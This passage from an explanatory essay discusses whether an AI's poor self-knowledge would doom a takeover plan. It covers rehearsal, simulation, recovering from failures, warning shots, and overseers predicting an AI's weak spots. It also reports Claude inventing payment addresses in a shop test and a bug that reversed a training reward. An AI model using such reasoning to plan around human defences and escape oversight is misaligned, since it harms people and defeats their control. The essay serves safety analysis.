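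It is also unclear how readily AI systems will correct even the general kind. No model fully did so in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. FS gives perhaps a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of dangerous actions will be much worse than people at learning from mistakes. FS also suspects that curing overconfidence could damage an AI's other abilities. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on small models, one training method caused such damage and another did not.

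Records show some failures more clearly than others. Toner describes a test in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop for the staff. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and it sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up. The accounts would reveal both mistakes, since money went missing or never arrived. Claude also failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Accounts don't record sales that never happened, so an AI that learned only from them would never discover this weakness.

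Where there are no records, an AI may be able to rehearse. The manufacturer can run a pilot production line or stage a mock inspection. One of juggins's readers suggested that a very capable AI could think for the equivalent of 1,000 years and then try 100 different plans at once, only one of which would have to work. If each plan had a 5% chance of success and the plans failed for unrelated reasons, at least one would work 99% of the time. But if they all depended on the same mistaken belief about how people would react, they would mostly fail together, and 100 tries could be little better than one. Trying 100 plans at once also takes money, and people who see the first few fail may stop the rest.

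Another reader put more faith in simulation, arguing that it would in time remove nearly all mistakes. A simulation can contain millions of identical objects, such as atoms, that all obey the same few rules, so the AI needs relatively little data to fit it to the world. titotal's own work is evidence against this. An exact quantum calculation for even a few atoms can require more memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and then test how good they are by experiment.

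In the factory example, simulation would probably help a lot with the production line but much less with the town, because a simulated neighbour raises only the objections that follow from what the AI already believes about neighbours. titotal gives an extreme example of this problem, an AI that is almost certain the Earth is flat. Studying more evidence won't make it a good scientist, because it will explain each new photograph as part of a conspiracy.

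### Recovering from failures

If the AI misses a weakness, the plan may still succeed. A town that refuses a permit may grant it after a second application, and a supplier who sends bad parts can be replaced. Suppose the AI misses each weakness 20% of the time, as before, but can repair half of the resulting failures. Each weak part then ruins the plan 10% of the time, and the chance of getting through all three rises from 51% to 73%. If the AI can repair nine failures in ten, the chance is 94%, which is higher than with an independent second checker.

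Recovering from failures therefore helps a plan as much as the AI knowing its own limits well, if the AI finds out about a failure soon enough and has the time and money to fix it. Recovery helps least when the damage is permanent, as with a factory built on land that floods, or when nobody learns that anything went wrong.

titotal argues that an AI seeking to take over would have few chances to recover, because if people discover the plan before the AI is strong enough to defeat them, it loses. titotal expects AIs able to attempt a takeover to appear long before any AI able to succeed. Failed attempts would serve as warning shots, after which governments would tighten security, pay for more safety research and perhaps ban some kinds of AI, so each later attempt would be harder. A reader in Hua's thread also expects warning shots, because the first AIs to try would have poor estimates of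 their chances and fail partway through.

A reader of *The bullseye framework* objected that if one AI fails, people will simply build a more capable one. titotal answered that the failures change what the next AI faces, and that humanity wins if its defences improve faster than the AI does. Nobody has shown which would improve faster.

Kendiukhov disputes the assumption that the plan must go well. Most takeover stories give the AI extraordinary skill because the humans in them are assumed to respond competently, and Kendiukhov thinks a moderately capable AI might do catastrophic harm if the response were poor enough. In one example, a bug at OpenAI reversed a training reward, so a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could, even though its trainers had been giving such text low ratings. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Kendiukhov also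 imagines governments ordering companies to drop safety measures and officials playing down early deaths.

These examples show that AI companies make basic mistakes. They are weaker evidence about how people would respond to an open threat, and titotal thinks people would then take drastic measures. But Kendiukhov is right that how well an AI must do each part of a plan depends on the opposition. If people don't correct or exploit the AI's early mistakes, a part that would otherwise be too weak may be good enough.

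Even a failed plan could be a disaster. titotal considers a flawed AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it. The sceptical argument gives some reason to expect such plans to fail, but much less to expect them to fail harmlessly.

### Why better self-knowledge cuts both ways

An AI that knows its limits is better for the manufacturer because it wastes less of the lawyer's time and is less likely to build on land that floods. The benefits are larger when the work is dangerous. Hua worries that an AI with no bad intentions could design a powerful technology, or help build a more capable AI, and wrongly believe it had made the result safe. juggins likewise thinks that fallibility makes very capable AI more dangerous, because it could cause a catastrophe by accident as well as on purpose.

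The same ability would help an AI, or a person using one, carry out a harmful plan. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. They warn that self-knowledge could improve quickly in future models, and recommend continued testing.

Self-knowledge may add more to a harmful plan than to an ordinary one, because the manufacturer has many substitutes for it. Suppose the AI's chance of noticing each of the three weaknesses in the factory plan rises from 80% to 95%. If an independent checker also reviews the plan, the chance of catching all three rises from 88% to 97%. Without the checker, it rises from 51% to 86%. An AI working against the people around it would find it harder to get honest reviews, use other people's records, rehearse in the open or try again after a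 failure, so it would depend more on knowing its own limits. Kendiukhov's willing helpers would narrow this difference.

Better self-knowledge would also change which plans an AI attempts. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal notes that weaker AIs might not try to take over because they correctly judge that they would lose. That would prevent some harmful failures but also remove the warning shots that titotal is counting on. If people saw no failed attempts, they couldn't tell whether no AI wanted to take over or none yet expected to succeed.

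Buck, another reader in Hua's thread, agrees with JG that an AI capable of taking over could probably handle its own overconfidence. But he thinks it is still reasonable to study the weaknesses of earlier AIs, because those AIs may be helping people prepare for later ones and would do it badly if they overrated their work. On this view, leaving AI systems ignorant of their limits would be a poor safety measure, because it would hamper the systems people rely on for safety research, and the most dangerous systems might learn their limits anyway.

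Toner suggests that if AI stays uneven, people working with it can make up for its weak points, and that using people and other AI systems to monitor and restrict a powerful AI is more likely to work. This oversight protects people best if the overseers know the AI's weak spots at least as well as the AI does. Developers can test for that by having the AI and its overseers each predict where the AI will fail, then comparing both sets of predictions with the results.
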